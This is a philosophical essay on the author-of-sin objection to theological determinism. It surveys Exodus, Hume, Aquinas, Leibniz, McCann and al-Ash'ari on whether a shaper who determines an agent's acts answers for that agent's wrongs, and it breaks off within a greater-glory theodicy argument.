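# The author-of-sin objection and who answers for the deeds of a shaped agent

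## What does it mean to call God the author of sin?

The author-of-sin objection is an argument against theological determinism, the view that God determines every event, including human choices. Critics argue that if God determines even wicked choices, then God is the author of their wickedness, which a perfectly good God could not be. The objection raises a more general question about whether shapers, meaning agents who give other agents the dispositions from which they act, must answer for the wrongs those agents do. Theological determinism is the extreme case because God's shaping would be total.

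### Pharaoh's heart

The best-known example comes from Exodus. Moses asks Pharaoh, the king of Egypt, to release the Israelite slaves. Pharaoh refuses, and God sends one plague after another. God had already told Moses that he would harden Pharaoh's heart. Partway through the plagues, in *Exodus 10:1-2*, God says he has hardened the hearts of Pharaoh and his officials in order to show his signs among them, and so that the Israelites will have a story to tell their grandchildren. God continues to punish Pharaoh for refusing.

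The biblical text is inconsistent about who hardened Pharaoh's heart. *Hardened Hearts*, a study page on the Bible site AlHaTorah, lists twenty verses on the subject. Ten make God the agent, four make Pharaoh the agent, and six say only that the heart was hard. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, held that Pharaoh refused freely at first, and that God then took away his free choice as punishment. In *Taking Control of the Story*, the biblical scholar David Frankel (2016) raises two difficulties for that reading. God announces the hardening before the plagues start, and although God hardens the heart at the plague of boils, it hardens by itself again at the next plague. Frankel thinks the inconsistency came from editors. In his view, Pharaoh's stubbornness surprises God in the oldest layer of the story, and God foresees it in a later layer. The last editors made God its cause because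 they wanted every event in Israel's sacred history to be inevitable.

Early rabbis saw this danger. In a passage of the commentary *Midrash Rabbah* that appears in Sefaria's *How does Hashem "hardening the heart of Pharaoh" not violate his humanity*, Rabbi Yochanan remarks that the verse gives heretics a pretext for claiming that God did not let Pharaoh repent. Shimon ben Lakish answers that God warns a man three times before closing the door of repentance, and that Pharaoh had ignored five requests. His answer is again the punishment reading, which works only if the earlier refusals were Pharaoh's own. It gives little help to a theological determinist, who holds that God determined those refusals too.

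Visala (2022), in *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem of Divine Manipulation?*, draws three questions from the story: whether God's manipulation excuses Pharaoh, whether God was justified in manipulating him, and whether God thereby loses the moral standing to judge him. Answering one question doesn't necessarily settle the others. Pharaoh could be guilty and God also in the wrong, as when someone bribes an official who gladly takes the money. Or God could have had excellent reasons for hardening Pharaoh and still lack the standing to condemn him.

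Visala changes the story slightly to show that the case matters beyond one king on one occasion. In the altered version, God never reaches into Pharaoh's mind. He instead arranges the history, the environment and the king's character so that Pharaoh is certain to refuse when Moses arrives. Theological determinists believe that God stands in something like this relation to everybody, so the three questions arise about every wrongdoer who ever lived. Philosophers use what they call manipulation arguments to examine whether arranging a character from the outset differs in some important way from meddling with it later.

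### Theological determinism and the Westminster formula

Stating the view takes some care, because many of its opponents also believe that God governs everything. An opponent can hold that God foresees a murder, allows it and puts it to use. To keep such people out, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism* suggests a definition in terms of an unconditional decree, one that God makes without consulting anything outside himself. Furlong and Vicens, in *Theological Determinism*, quote a stricter formula from the philosopher Heath White, which has two parts:

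- The facts about God's will entail every other contingent fact, that is, every other fact that could have been otherwise.
- The facts about God's will come before all those other facts in the order of explanation.

Without the clause about explanation, a God who merely ratified what people were going to do anyway would count as determining what they did. White also avoids the word "cause", which suits theologians who think that God is not one cause among others and that calling him a cause puts him on the level of creatures.

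God might determine events in two ways. In one, which Furlong explains in *The Challenges of Divine Determinism*, God creates the first state of a universe with deterministic laws, and everything else follows like a chain reaction. In the other, God acts directly in each event, somewhat as a novelist writes every line of a book. Only the first way makes God remote from any given crime, but he determines every detail in both.

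Furlong offers John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Reformer, as a clear example of someone who held the view. Calvin imagines a merchant who strays from his companions in a wood, stumbles on a den of robbers and is killed, and he insists that God decreed this death as well as foreseeing it. Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century New England theologian, argued for the same position. He reasoned that every event has a necessary connection with something before it, and that these connections lead back to God's own conduct, either his acting or his holding back. Since God designs his conduct with its consequences in view, Edwards concluded, he designs everything. Augustine, Aquinas, Descartes and Leibniz are often said to have held the view too, but scholars dispute how far each of them did. White defends it today.

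Some defenders of determinism argue that God could not know the future unless he had settled it. Others argue that a God who left human choices open would be gambling with his creation, or would depend on creatures for part of what he knows. For these reasons, a believer who finds the author-of-sin objection strong might still try to answer it before giving up determinism.

*The Westminster Confession of Faith* is the most quoted attempt to hold both that God ordains everything and that he is not the author of sin. In 1643 the English Parliament summoned a body of divines to Westminster Abbey to advise it on the worship and doctrine of the Church of England. This Westminster Assembly wrote the Confession, which Reformed churches around the world later adopted, according to the introduction to one church's edition. In the chapter on God's decree, the divines wrote that God freely settled everything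 that happens and that his decision cannot change. They denied that this makes him "the author of sin" or that the decree does violence to the will of creatures. The proof texts for the denial include James 1:13, which says that God tempts nobody.

Two later passages show how the divines meant to keep the halves together. They wrote that God's providence extends even to the fall of Adam and all other sins, and by more than "a bare permission", but that the sinfulness comes only from the creature. On hardening, they followed the punishment reading. God withholds grace from wicked men for their former sins, sometimes withdraws gifts they had, and exposes them to things that their corruption turns into occasions of sin, so they harden themselves. These passages state what a determinist would like to be true but don't explain how it could be true, which is what those who raise the objection want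 to know.

### Sin, responsibility and freedom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* uses "sin" in the plain sense of willful wrongdoing. The Westminster divines defined sin as transgression of God's law and used the word more broadly, to include the corrupted nature that people inherit from Adam. The philosophical dispute is mostly about acts, such as murders, lies, and Pharaoh's refusals.

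A person can be responsible for an act in more than one way. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. A dog that knocks over a lamp and starts a fire is causally responsible for the fire, but nobody thinks the dog is guilty. Moral responsibility is the relation to an act or outcome that can make a person deserve blame or praise for it. Philosophers often specify that they mean basic desert, which is deserving blame or praise simply because of what one did. People also blame for other purposes, such as deterring an offender or improving a child, and we could still blame for those purposes even if nobody deserved anything in the basic sense. The philosopher Derk Pereboom thinks that this is our situation, and that guilt, forgiveness and even divine punishment don't require basic desert.

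Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and morally responsible even if something determined their acts. Compatibilists usually judge this by how the agent came to act. Thomas Hobbes asked only whether anything stopped the person from doing what he willed. More recent compatibilists ask whether the person was sensitive to reasons, or had the will he wanted to have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that none of these tests sets a condition on the act's first causes. A Pharaoh who weighs Moses' request and rejects it because he values his slaves more than their freedom might pass them all, whoever gave him those values.

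Incompatibilists think such tests are flawed because they leave out first causes. They hold that if something determined a person's act, the person did not act freely and is not morally responsible for it. Their leading argument, the Consequence Argument, is that we have no control over the distant past or the laws of nature, and so no control over whatever follows from them. The reasoning looks much the same if God's will replaces the past and the laws. In a review of Furlong's book, Vicens reports Furlong's conclusion that arguments of this style threaten divine and natural determinism equally. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), believe that people are free and conclude that determinism is false, while hard determinists accept determinism and conclude that people are not free.

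### Hume's dilemma

The most famous statement of the objection comes from a compatibilist, the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his first *Enquiry* (1748), he argued that liberty is only the power to act or not to act as one wills, and that anybody who is not a prisoner in chains has it. He also claimed that blame requires necessity, because an act that did not spring from something lasting in a person's character would leave the person as innocent as before. Hume then let an imaginary critic ask where that character came from.

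The critic traces a chain of necessary causes from every human volition back to the Creator, who set the machine going and put each being in its place. Either human actions are then not wicked at all, because they proceed from so good a cause, or they are wicked and their Creator shares the guilt. To support the second conclusion, the critic appeals to a man who fires a mine, an explosive charge lit by a train of gunpowder. The man is answerable for everything the explosion does, however long the train, and likewise whoever starts a necessary chain is the author of all that follows. A human being might plead that he did not know what would happen or could not prevent it, but God has neither excuse: "He foresaw, he ordained, he intended all those actions of men". The critic finds both conclusions absurd and impious, so he rejects the doctrine that led to them.

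Hume's critic maintains that the being who starts a chain of causes must "both bear the blame and acquire the praise". So if God takes the guilt of the murderer, he also takes the credit of the rescuer, and the rescuer's own credit comes into question. The Westminster divines, however, traced the salvation of the elect to God, to the praise of his grace, and traced sinfulness to the creature alone. Anyone who wants that asymmetry has to find a ground for it elsewhere, because the comparison with the mine offers none.

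The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because gunpowder does not deliberate. The man with the match is the only person in the story, so the case cannot show who is to blame when one of the links is a person who considers the matter and decides to do wrong. The critic also changes his conclusion. He first says that wicked acts involve the Creator "in the same guilt", which leaves the human sinner guilty too, but a few lines later he holds the Deity accountable and not man. He does not defend the further assumption this last step needs, that responsibility for an act is a fixed quantity, so that one party can bear more only if the other bears less.

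Hume answers half of the objection. He argues that crimes remain crimes even if everything is for the best in the universe as a whole, because our sense of vice and virtue comes from how actions affect the people around us. No theory about the whole will change that sense, just as it won't comfort a man with gout or make a robbery victim less angry at the thief. But Hume cannot explain how God could be the "mediate cause" of everything people do without being the author of sin. He calls this a mystery, and writes that defending absolute decrees while clearing God of authorship has so far exceeded "all the power of philosophy". He recommends returning to the study of common life. It is hard to be sure how piously he meant this, but his diagnosis is fair, because compatibilism alone may preserve the sinner's responsibility without settling whether God is also responsible.

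### One argument, four charges

Stripped of its gunpowder, the objection comes to this:

1. If theological determinism is true, God determines every human act, including every sinful act.
2. Whoever determines a sinful act is the author of the sin in it.
3. God, being perfect, is not the author of sin.
4. People do commit sinful acts.
5. Therefore theological determinism is false.

Premise 1 only unpacks the definition. Theists who reject determinism can accept the argument and its conclusion, as Molinists and open theists do. Molinists think that God knows what every possible person would freely do in any situation and chooses which situations to create. Open theists think that God leaves free choices undetermined and does not know them in advance. Determinists reply that a God who knowingly places people where they will sin, or who stands by when he could prevent a horror, also faces awkward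 questions. Even if they are right, their reply does not refute any of the argument's five lines.

The argument works only if "author" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Edwards gave the objection a section in *Freedom of the Will* and began with that word. In the lines that Echoing the Truth's *Edwards Answers, Is God the Author of Sin?* (2018) reprints, he says it is blasphemy to call God the author of sin if "author" means the sinner, the one who does the wicked thing. But he accepts that God permits sin and arranges matters so that it "will most certainly and infallibly follow". Critics object to this arranging, and few ever thought that God literally committed Pharaoh's sins. Their objection can contain at least four different charges.

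**God causes sin.** Furlong concentrates on this reading in *Divine Determinism and the Author of Sin Objection* (2019), a chapter of his book. The charge is that God is causally responsible for sin, even if he is not to blame for it. According to Vicens, Furlong's underlying worry is about purity, that a wholly good being should neither do wrong nor have any hand in producing it. Some defenders treat the evil in a sinful act as a privation, a lack of something that ought to be there. They deny premise 2 because they hold that God can determine the act without causing the sin in it. White also denies premise 2. James Anderson, another defender, accepts premise 2 but denies premise 3. He grants that God is the author of sin in a "relatively thin sense" but sees no threat to God's goodness in that.

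**God intends sin.** A dentist who drills a tooth causes pain without aiming at it. Hume's critic assumed that God, by contrast, aims at everything he brings about, and treated "ordained" and "intended" as equivalent. Furlong and Vicens treat whether God ordains sin and whether he intends it as separate questions. White and T. J. Mawson hold that a God who determines everything need not intend everything, which denies premise 2 on this reading. Alexander Pruss and Furlong see difficulties in that position. A determinist who gives it up has to deny premise 3 instead and maintain that a perfect being can intend a sinful act. Exodus makes this option both tempting and uncomfortable, because God states there his purpose in hardening Pharaoh's heart.

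**God is blameworthy for sin.** Here the charge becomes moral, and it corresponds to Visala's question whether God was justified. Vicens distinguishes it from the general problem of evil, which concerns whether God could have made a better world than this one. On the blameworthiness charge, it was impermissible for God to create this world whatever the alternatives were, because creating it meant cooperating with evil in a way that nobody may. The charge relies on Paul's principle that one must not do evil so that good may come. Most replies are therefore directed at premise 2. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject Paul's principle. Other defenders keep it for human beings but deny that it binds God, either because he has authority over creation or because he stands above morality. Hard determinists dispute premise 4. If "sin" means wrongdoing for which the wrongdoer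 deserves blame in the basic sense, they think there is none, so God cannot be to blame for any.

**God may not blame sinners.** This charge can hold even if the other three fail, though it departs furthest from the ordinary meaning of "author". It concerns standing, the entitlement to blame someone who deserves it. To include it, the argument needs two premises rewritten to say that whoever determines a sinful act loses the standing to condemn it, and that God has that standing. Few traditional believers would give up the second premise, since they expect God to judge the world. Determinists who answer this charge therefore generally dispute the first. They can do so while conceding that God caused Pharaoh's refusal, intended it, and had every right to bring it about.

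## Can God cause a sinful act without causing the sin in it?

The most direct answer to the charge that God causes sin is that he causes everything people do but not the sin in it. God could then cause Pharaoh's refusal, including every movement of his tongue, and the wickedness of the refusal would still be Pharaoh's alone. This answer works only if it is possible to cause an act without causing its wickedness.

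### The limping leg

Medieval theologians in western Christianity mostly held that every evil is a privation, a lack of what ought to be there. Blindness is an evil in a goat but not in a rock, because goats ought to see. Newlands (2014), in *Leibniz on Privations, Limitations, and the Metaphysics of Evil*, traces the view to the doctrines that whatever exists is good to the degree that it exists and that God is the source of everything that exists. If evil had an existence of its own, it would have to be good, and God would have made it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021), Christian thinkers still usually treat sin as a privation, for much the same reason.

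Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, applied this to human action by comparing sin to a limp. A lame man's power of movement causes all the movement in his limping, but the limp itself comes from his crooked leg. In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas attributes whatever is well formed in a sinful act to God as the prime agent, and the defect to the human will, the act's nearest cause.

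The comparison with a bent leg doesn't explain who bent the leg. Koons, in *Summa Theologiae, I, Q49, a1 and a2; I-II, Q9, a6*, explains that for Aquinas a good cause has a bad effect only if the cause or the thing it acts on is already deficient. God has no deficiencies, so the creature must have had one first. But on the traditional account, the first sin took place in a creation without defects. Aquinas thought that a person sins by failing to apply the moral rule, and that the will's freedom to act or not to act is enough to explain this failure. A theological determinist needs a further explanation, because on that view God also settled whether the person would apply the rule.

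W. Matthews Grant, a present-day defender of Aquinas, tries to show that the sinner's failure causes the sin while God's failure to prevent it does not. Vicens (2012), in *Divine Determinism*, sets out his argument, which starts from an aquarium. Fish food is still floating hours after somebody dropped it in. The fish explain this by not eating, but the plants, which didn't eat either, do not. Grant proposes that a thing causes an event by not doing something if and only if it meets three conditions:

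- Doing it would have prevented the event or made it unlikely.
- The thing had the power to do it.
- The thing ought to have done it.

A sinner who ignores the moral rule meets all three conditions. God meets the first two, but Grant denies that God meets the third, because God is subject to no rule outside himself. "Ought" applies only to things that must act to reach their own fulfilment, as an eagle must fly, and God is already complete.

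Vicens thinks Grant shifts between two meanings of "ought". If it concerns what is good for the agent, people sometimes ought to break the moral rule, because keeping it can harm them badly. If it is the moral "ought", God's completeness is irrelevant, because moral obligations concern the effects of one's acts on others. She also invents a case in which the third condition seems unnecessary. An evil demon determines everything that happens in a world. Kindness is not in his nature, so in Grant's sense there is no kindness he ought to have shown. Yet if people there sin and suffer because he withheld some act, he surely caused their sin and suffering.

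Vicens also doubts that every sin involves the kind of lack the reply requires. She borrows a contrast from the philosopher Todd Calder between a callous person, who does harm through lack of concern for the victim, and a malicious torturer, who wants the victim to suffer. The callous person fits the theory well. The torturer may lack compassion too, but that lack alone would make him merely callous, and his desire for the victim's suffering makes him malicious. Grant's most general answer is that the defect in any sin is its lack of conformity to the moral rule. Vicens replies that one could just as well call this the presence of a violation. Moreover, Grant needed to find a lack of being, and an act can lack a moral property without lacking any being. If the act's only defect is that it is wrong, then a God who causes the whole act leaves nothing for the sinner alone to cause.

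### Leibniz's two paintings

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz mocked the privation reply when he was young. In "The Author of Sin", a short piece from the early 1670s, he imagined a painter who makes two pictures that differ only in size. He thought it absurd to call the painter the author of everything real in both pictures but not of what the smaller one lacks, because the lack follows infallibly from what he painted and needs no author of its own. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* quotes this verdict. The current edition uses a similar comparison from another early paper, in which a violinist claims credit for two strokes of the bow but not for the discord they make.

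Newlands finds two premises in these comparisons. One is that the defect in a sin follows from the act's positive features. The other is that whoever causes something also causes what he knows will follow from it. Leibniz also objected that if a lack needs no cause, and God therefore doesn't cause the defect, then the sinner doesn't cause it either, and the defenders of God's justice have made sinners unpunishable.

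Newlands thinks neither objection would have troubled the medieval theologians much. They thought that the sinner's free will causes the defect in a sin, so they never said that the defect has no cause. They used privation to show that God need not be the author of sin, even though he is an immediate cause of every act, and not to prove that he isn't its author. That is a fair defence of Aquinas if he thought that God does not determine the will's failures. It doesn't help a determinist, who must either say that God determined the failure too or find something in the world that God did not determine.

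By about 1685 Leibniz was calling the privation reply "more solid than it first seems". Newlands argues that he had not really changed his mind, because he now meant something else by the reply. In Leibniz's new theory, every creature has an original limitation simply because it is not God, and this limitation is the root of evil. He compared God to a river carrying loaded boats. Each boat gets all its speed from the current, and its load makes it slow. The limits lie in the natures of possible creatures, which God understands but does not decide, just as he doesn't decide the geometry of a circle.

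Medieval theologians had already rejected something close to this view. They said that limits make a creature able to sin, but that being able to sin is not itself a sin, and that something else must explain why one limited creature sins and another doesn't. The river comparison also leaves out that God, unlike a river carrying boats, chose which limited creatures to create, knowing what each would do. Leibniz answered that God wills only the goods in the world he creates, and permits its sins because they are inseparable from the best world as a whole. This answer relies on permission and a greater good as well as the theory of privation.

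### Can anything cause a lack?

The modern debate over Aquinas's reply has centered on whether a lack can have a cause. In *Is God the Cause of Sin?*, Furlong (2014) considers three propositions that some theists accept: God's unstoppable causal activity guarantees every event in the world, people sin, and God is not the cause of sin. He concludes that defenders of the privation reply have answered some criticisms but have not reconciled the three. In *The Privation Solution*, Grant (2016) argues that Furlong's objection fails.

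Furlong returned to the subject in *Divine Determinism and the Author of Sin Objection* with three arguments against a version in which the defect in a sin is caused by another privation, not by God or any human act. He thinks that even if we grant this version's main claims, they don't show that God doesn't cause sin. It also faces the difficulty that Grant met, because if one lack can cause another, a defender needs some principle by which the sinner's omission counts as a cause and God's does not.

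Furlong suggests that determinists consider a bolder version, in which nothing can cause a privation, since a privation has no being at all. God then does not cause the defect, because nothing does. This breaks with Aquinas, who held in the *Summa Theologiae* that lacks can have two kinds of cause. He held that the absence of a cause can cause a lack, as the absence of the sun causes darkness, and that whatever causes a positive thing indirectly causes any lack that follows from it. A critic could turn this second rule against Aquinas, because in his view God causes the act from which the lack follows.

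The bolder version avoids that problem but is open to Leibniz's complaint that sinners would no longer cause their sins. Its defender can reply that a sinner is guilty because he performed a defective act, even if he did not cause the defect, and that God did not perform the act. This is a reasonable account of the sinner's guilt, but it is less clear that it absolves God. Blindness is the stock medieval example of a privation. Even if nothing can cause blindness, we will still hold a man who puts out another man's eyes answerable for it, because he destroyed the eyes knowing what would follow. On the determinist view, God also produces the sinful act knowing what will follow. Whatever principle makes the attacker answerable for the blindness therefore seems to make God answerable for the sin.

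Alexander Pruss (2025), in *Towards a solution to the "God as author of evil" problem*, has tried another way of showing that a lack is central to a sinful act. He imagines two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a calculus exam graded on a curve. Alice has missed three weeks of class. Bob falsely tells her that the derivative of the logarithm is the exponential, so that she will do badly and he will look better to a doctoral programme. God can cause the movements of Bob's mouth and the sounds in the air without causing anything wicked, since Bob might innocently make the same sounds in a play. But Bob also intends to assert a falsehood that Alice will believe. Falsity may be a lack, a failure to match reality, but intending falsity looks like a positive act of will, and if God causes that act, he causes something wicked.

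Pruss's solution is that the intention may consist partly of absences. Printed words depend on where the ink is missing as much as on where it is, and a page completely covered in ink has no words on it. Suppose you and a friend agree to draw a solid black rectangle. You ink an area that happens to have the shape of Bob's false sentence, and your friend is supposed to ink the rest but never does. You put all the ink on the page, yet you are not responsible for the sentence. If thoughts are like this, God could cause everything positive in Bob's intention without being responsible for the intention.

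The proposal commits its defender to a particular view of how minds encode thoughts that nobody has independent reason to accept. Pruss limits the commitment by requiring gaps only in intentions to produce something negative, such as falsehood. That would cover Calder's torturer only if pain also counts as negative. Pruss is "not very happy" with the solution. In the rectangle story the friend lets you down, but God has no friend who was supposed to fill in the rest. Like Leibniz's painter, God chooses what to leave out. He inks the letters and leaves the surrounding space blank, and Pruss still worries that this makes God responsible for the sentence.

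### Permission and the absent sun

Aquinas's prime and proximate agents belong to a wider distinction between primary and secondary causes. God, as primary cause, gives creatures their existence, their powers and the exercise of those powers. Creatures, as secondary causes, really bring things about. Fire burns wood even though God is at work in the burning, and Pharaoh likewise refuses Moses even though God is at work in the refusal.

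This protects Pharaoh's agency better than it protects God's innocence. The medieval theologians insisted that God is an immediate source of every action, not merely a remote one. Some modern followers of Aquinas go further and deny that God is a cause in the sense that creatures are. The Dominican philosopher Herbert McCabe held that only we cause our free acts, because God is not one existing thing among others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theological determinism, McCabe did not mean that God leaves those acts undetermined. A critic can therefore drop the word "cause" and ask how God can determine a murder without being the author of what is wrong with it.

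Reformed theologians have more often appealed to permission. They say that God actively brings the saved to faith and good works, but merely passes over the rest and leaves them to their sins. John Calvin, whom they follow on much else, rejected this view. Some of his contemporaries argued that the wicked perish because God permits it, not because he wills it. Calvin asked, in a passage Vicens quotes, why we should speak of permission "unless it is because God so wills". He found it incredible that God would leave the condition of his chief creature unsettled.

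The philosopher Paul Helm tries to defend the word "permission" by distinguishing two kinds. If John goes abroad and lets Joe use his car, John's permission is general, because Joe can drive wherever he likes. A God who gave only general permission would not determine anything Joe did. With specific permission, God ordains all the circumstances needed for one particular evil act and does not prevent it, but he does not perform it. Peter Byrne, another philosopher of religion, objects that this describes good acts equally well. God ordains their circumstances too, and does not perform them either, so Helm's account does not distinguish what God does from what he permits.

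A Calvinist can restore the contrast by arguing that, since Adam's fall, human corruption makes people always sin when left alone, and only God's intervention makes them do good. Vicens replies that if God actively caused the fall, he also caused the corruption and its results. If something else caused the fall, such as the serpent's temptation, the same question arises about that cause, and so on back to the first event in the series. God cannot have merely permitted the first event, because there were no earlier circumstances for him to ordain. He must have actively caused it, and so caused everything it made certain. Only an uncaused event could interrupt the series, and determinism rules out uncaused events.

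Jonathan Edwards anticipated an objection like this in *Freedom of the Will* (1754). His section headed *Concerning that objection against the doctrine which has been maintained* is partly a reply to Daniel Whitby, an Arminian (a Protestant who opposed Calvin's followers on grace and free will). Whitby had argued that if people are bound to sin whenever God withholds his help, God is as much the author of the sin as if he had produced it. Edwards replies that Whitby himself believed God had forsaken the devils so completely that they could do only evil. By Whitby's principle, God would then be the author of their malice. The reply is good against Whitby, but other critics can avoid it by rejecting his belief about devils.

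Edwards then compares God to the sun. The sun's presence causes daylight, warmth, and the shine of gold and diamonds. When it sets, darkness and frost follow with equal certainty, but the sun's movement is only their occasion and does not produce them. If the sun did produce cold and darkness, we could infer that it was itself cold and dark, but since they come only when it leaves, we should infer the opposite. Edwards argues that, in the same way, people sin only when God leaves them to themselves, and that this is evidence of God's holiness.

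Edwards's argument is a rather strong answer to one form of the objection. Some critics think that a God who causes sin must have something sinful in him, and Edwards shows that this doesn't follow when the cause works by withdrawing. But Aquinas used the same example of the sun to show that an absence does cause darkness, and we ordinarily speak that way too. Edwards also admits that God, unlike the sun, arranges for the sin to follow. Someone who switches off the lights on a staircase, knowing exactly who will fall, has only removed something and has not become dark himself, but we would still ask what he intended.

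A determinist could avoid these problems by defining permission in terms of God's will. In an early dialogue on evil, Leibniz said that a person permits something when he wills neither that it happen nor that it not happen, but knowingly wills something else from which it follows, believing that he has a duty to do so. Permission in this sense is compatible with determinism, but it bears on whether God intends sin and leaves open whether he causes it. Similarly, the painter may not have wanted the small picture to lack anything, but that doesn't settle whether he caused the lack.

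### The novelist

Hugh McCann, a philosopher who died in 2016, held that God is as closely involved in sinful acts as a novelist is in her story. But he wrote that a novelist never makes her characters do anything; she "only makes them doing it". She creates a murderer in the act of murdering, rather than creating him first and then pushing him towards the victim. McCann thought that God likewise creates people and their acts of will together, in one act. On his view, God does not operate on people, and they have no earlier state for him to override.

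In McCann's example, Smith decides to kill Jones. Smith alone forms the intention to kill, so the decision and its guilt belong to him. God instead wills that this act of deciding occur. If God is guilty of anything, it must be of willing this, but McCann argues separately that God cannot be guilty of it, because he is not bound by morality as we are.

One objection is that novels contain no real murders. Agatha Christie wrongs no one when her characters are poisoned, because they do not exist, whereas Jones really died. McCann can reply that the comparison concerns how an author is related to a character's act, and that God's characters are real because God, unlike a novelist, can give them existence. This seems to be the right reading of McCann, but it also means that the novelist's innocence, which may have made the comparison attractive, does not carry over to God.

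McCann also claims that people whom God creates in this way are free in the libertarian sense. The reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this. McCann says that if a person had willed differently, God would have willed differently too. A compatibilist makes an exactly parallel claim about natural determinism: if a person had acted differently, the past or the laws of nature would have been different. McCann answers that God's creative will is not a process that operates on us as natural causes do. The reviewer does not think this difference is enough.

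Katherin Rogers objects on different grounds. She follows Anselm of Canterbury, the eleventh-century theologian, who held that God causes everything that exists but does not cause sin. On her reading of Anselm, God gives people their desires and the power to choose between them. When someone holds to one desire over another, the choice adds no new thing to the world, so God can be the source of everything that exists without being the source of the choice. Anselm thus keeps something like the privation reply but leaves the choice to the creature, so he is not a determinist.

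Rogers argues that McCann's God is an unloving deceiver even if he is not a sinner. Smith's case illustrates the charge of deceit. God forbids murder, implying to Smith that God doesn't want him to kill Jones, but God also wills Smith's decision to kill him. In *God, Sin, and Rogers on Anselm*, McCann (2009) replies that Rogers has not shown that his account makes God a deceiver. He adds that if Anselm's view really differs from his own, she has given no reason to think Anselm's is correct. They also disagree about whether repentant sinners are safer in a world where God has full sovereignty over human willing, as McCann believed.

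A defender of McCann could say that a command tells people what they must do, not what the commander will bring about. An officer who orders his men to hold a bridge, expecting them to fail, has not lied to them. This may answer the charge so far as it rests on commands, but it is a weaker reply to passages such as Ezekiel 33:11. There God says that he takes no pleasure in the death of the wicked and wants them to turn and live, so Smith could fairly complain that God told him one thing and wrote another.

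### Creation and acquisition in Islamic theology

Muslim theologians had argued over the same problem long before Aquinas. The Mu'tazilites, a school that arose in Iraq in the eighth century, held that God creates human beings and gives them the power to act, but that they produce their own acts, including sins such as lying and theft. One of their main reasons was that our acts regularly follow our intentions and motives, which is how we recognise anything as somebody's doing. The other was that God, who is just, would not punish people for what he himself had made.

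Abu al-Hasan al-Ash'ari, who died around 935, broke with this school at about the age of forty. He thought its doctrine made every human being a creator alongside God. He read Qur'an 37:96 as saying that God created you and what you do, and concluded that God creates each human act and the human being acquires it. The Arabic word for this acquisition, *kasb*, also means earning.

Al-Ash'ari explained the difference that acquisition makes by comparing a man shaking with palsy or fever to a man walking about. God creates both movements, but anyone can tell from his own case that they differ. As the walker moves, God also creates in him a power over the movement, which the shaking man lacks. An act that occurs together with such a power is acquired, and the person who acquires it answers for it.

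The Mu'tazilites objected to al-Ash'ari that if God creates people's unjust acts, God must be unjust. Al-Ash'ari replied that God creates the injustice as theirs and not as his own, just as God can create a movement in a body without himself moving. A thousand years later, McCann reasoned the same way about Smith's decision, saying that the act characterizes the one who does it and that creating someone else's act is not the same as doing it.

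The standing objection to acquisition is that nobody can say what the human being contributes if God creates the act and the human power that comes with it has no effect on it. "Subtler than the acquisition of al-Ash'ari" became proverbial for anything too subtle to grasp. Some of his followers tried to give the human being a larger role. Al-Baqillani, who died in 1013, suggested that God creates the movement and human power determines what sort of act it is, so the same bow may be worship of God or of an idol. This resembles Aquinas's distinction between an act and its defect, and it has a similar problem. If the character of the act is something real, then God did not create everything real, and the Mu'tazilites were right. If it is nothing real, it is hard to see how a person could deserve punishment for it.

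An Ash'arite can answer that everybody can tell walking from shaking, whether or not anyone can explain the difference. Compatibilists say much the same about acting on one's own will, and they too hold people answerable for that reason. This may be enough to make the walker answerable for where he goes, but it doesn't show that God has no share in it. Al-Ash'ari's remark about injustice shows only that God's share differs from the walker's.

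### Finite shapers

Some of these replies would be useless to a parent, a manipulator or any other finite shaper. Al-Ash'ari's reply depends on the claim that God alone creates, which means that a finite shaper creates nobody's acts. McCann's novelist creates whole persons together with their decisions, whereas a finite shaper who fixes an agent's dispositions from the start still leaves the agent to act later. McCann conceded that you or I would be at fault if we contrived to have Smith decide on murder. The bolder form of the privation reply holds that nothing can cause a lack, which would excuse any shaper, but it would also excuse a man who puts out another's eyes. Theologians found privation attractive because they needed to make God the source of all being, and nobody needs to make that claim about a finite shaper.

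Aquinas's analogy of the limp suits a finite shaper better than it suits God. A teacher who trains a cruel boy to box gives him strength and skill, but if he was cruel before the lessons began, she can truthfully say that she didn't make him so. A God who determines everything can't point to a crookedness that existed earlier and independently of him. The excuse of having only permitted a wrong also fits creatures better. If John lends Joe a car and Joe robs a bank, John can say that he only let Joe drive, since he did not settle where Joe would go. The more closely a shaper fixes what the shaped agent will do, the less this excuse applies, and a manipulator who arranged for the robbery would be in the position of Helm's God.

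Al-Ash'ari and McCann both remark that an act belongs to the one who does it, but anyone who shapes another agent could say the same. A mother who raises her son to steal does not become the thief when he steals. She can still be to blame for raising him that way, regardless of whose act the theft is.

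## If God has good reasons, is ordaining evil still wrong?

A surgeon who amputates a leg causes a serious injury and intends it, but does nothing wrong if the patient would die without the operation. Many theological determinists defend God similarly. They concede that he ordains every sin, and some also concede that he causes it, but they argue that his reasons are good enough to free him from blame.

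### What could sin be good for?

Vicens sets two conditions for a defence of this kind. God must be unable to get the good without the evil, and the good must outweigh the evil. The first condition is harder for God to meet than for a surgeon, because an omnipotent being has many more ways of getting what he wants.

The best-known candidate is free will. God gave people freedom because it is valuable, and they misused it. This defence assumes that God could not have made people free and also determined that they would always choose well. Most compatibilists think he could have, so compatibilists who are determinists usually look for another good. John Hick, a philosopher of religion, proposed the kind of character that people build through struggle and temptation. The philosopher Eleonore Stump suggested that sin and suffering make people willing to accept salvation. Neither was a determinist,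 but Pereboom argues that Stump's proposal doesn't need free will. Vicens finds it implausible that goods like these require sin if God determines everything. Such a God could presumably determine each step of a person's growth without including any crimes.

Forgiveness and mercy meet the first condition more easily, because nobody can forgive a wrong that nobody did. The theologian Scott Christensen builds on this in what he calls a greater-glory theodicy (a theodicy is an account of why God allows or ordains evil). Cottrell (2025), in *Compatibilist Freedom in the Garden*, adopts the argument, which runs as follows:

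1. God created the world to display his glory as fully as possible, especially to human beings.
2. Christ's death to redeem sinners displays it most fully.
3. People would not need redemption if they had not sinned.
4. Therefore God's purpose required human sin.

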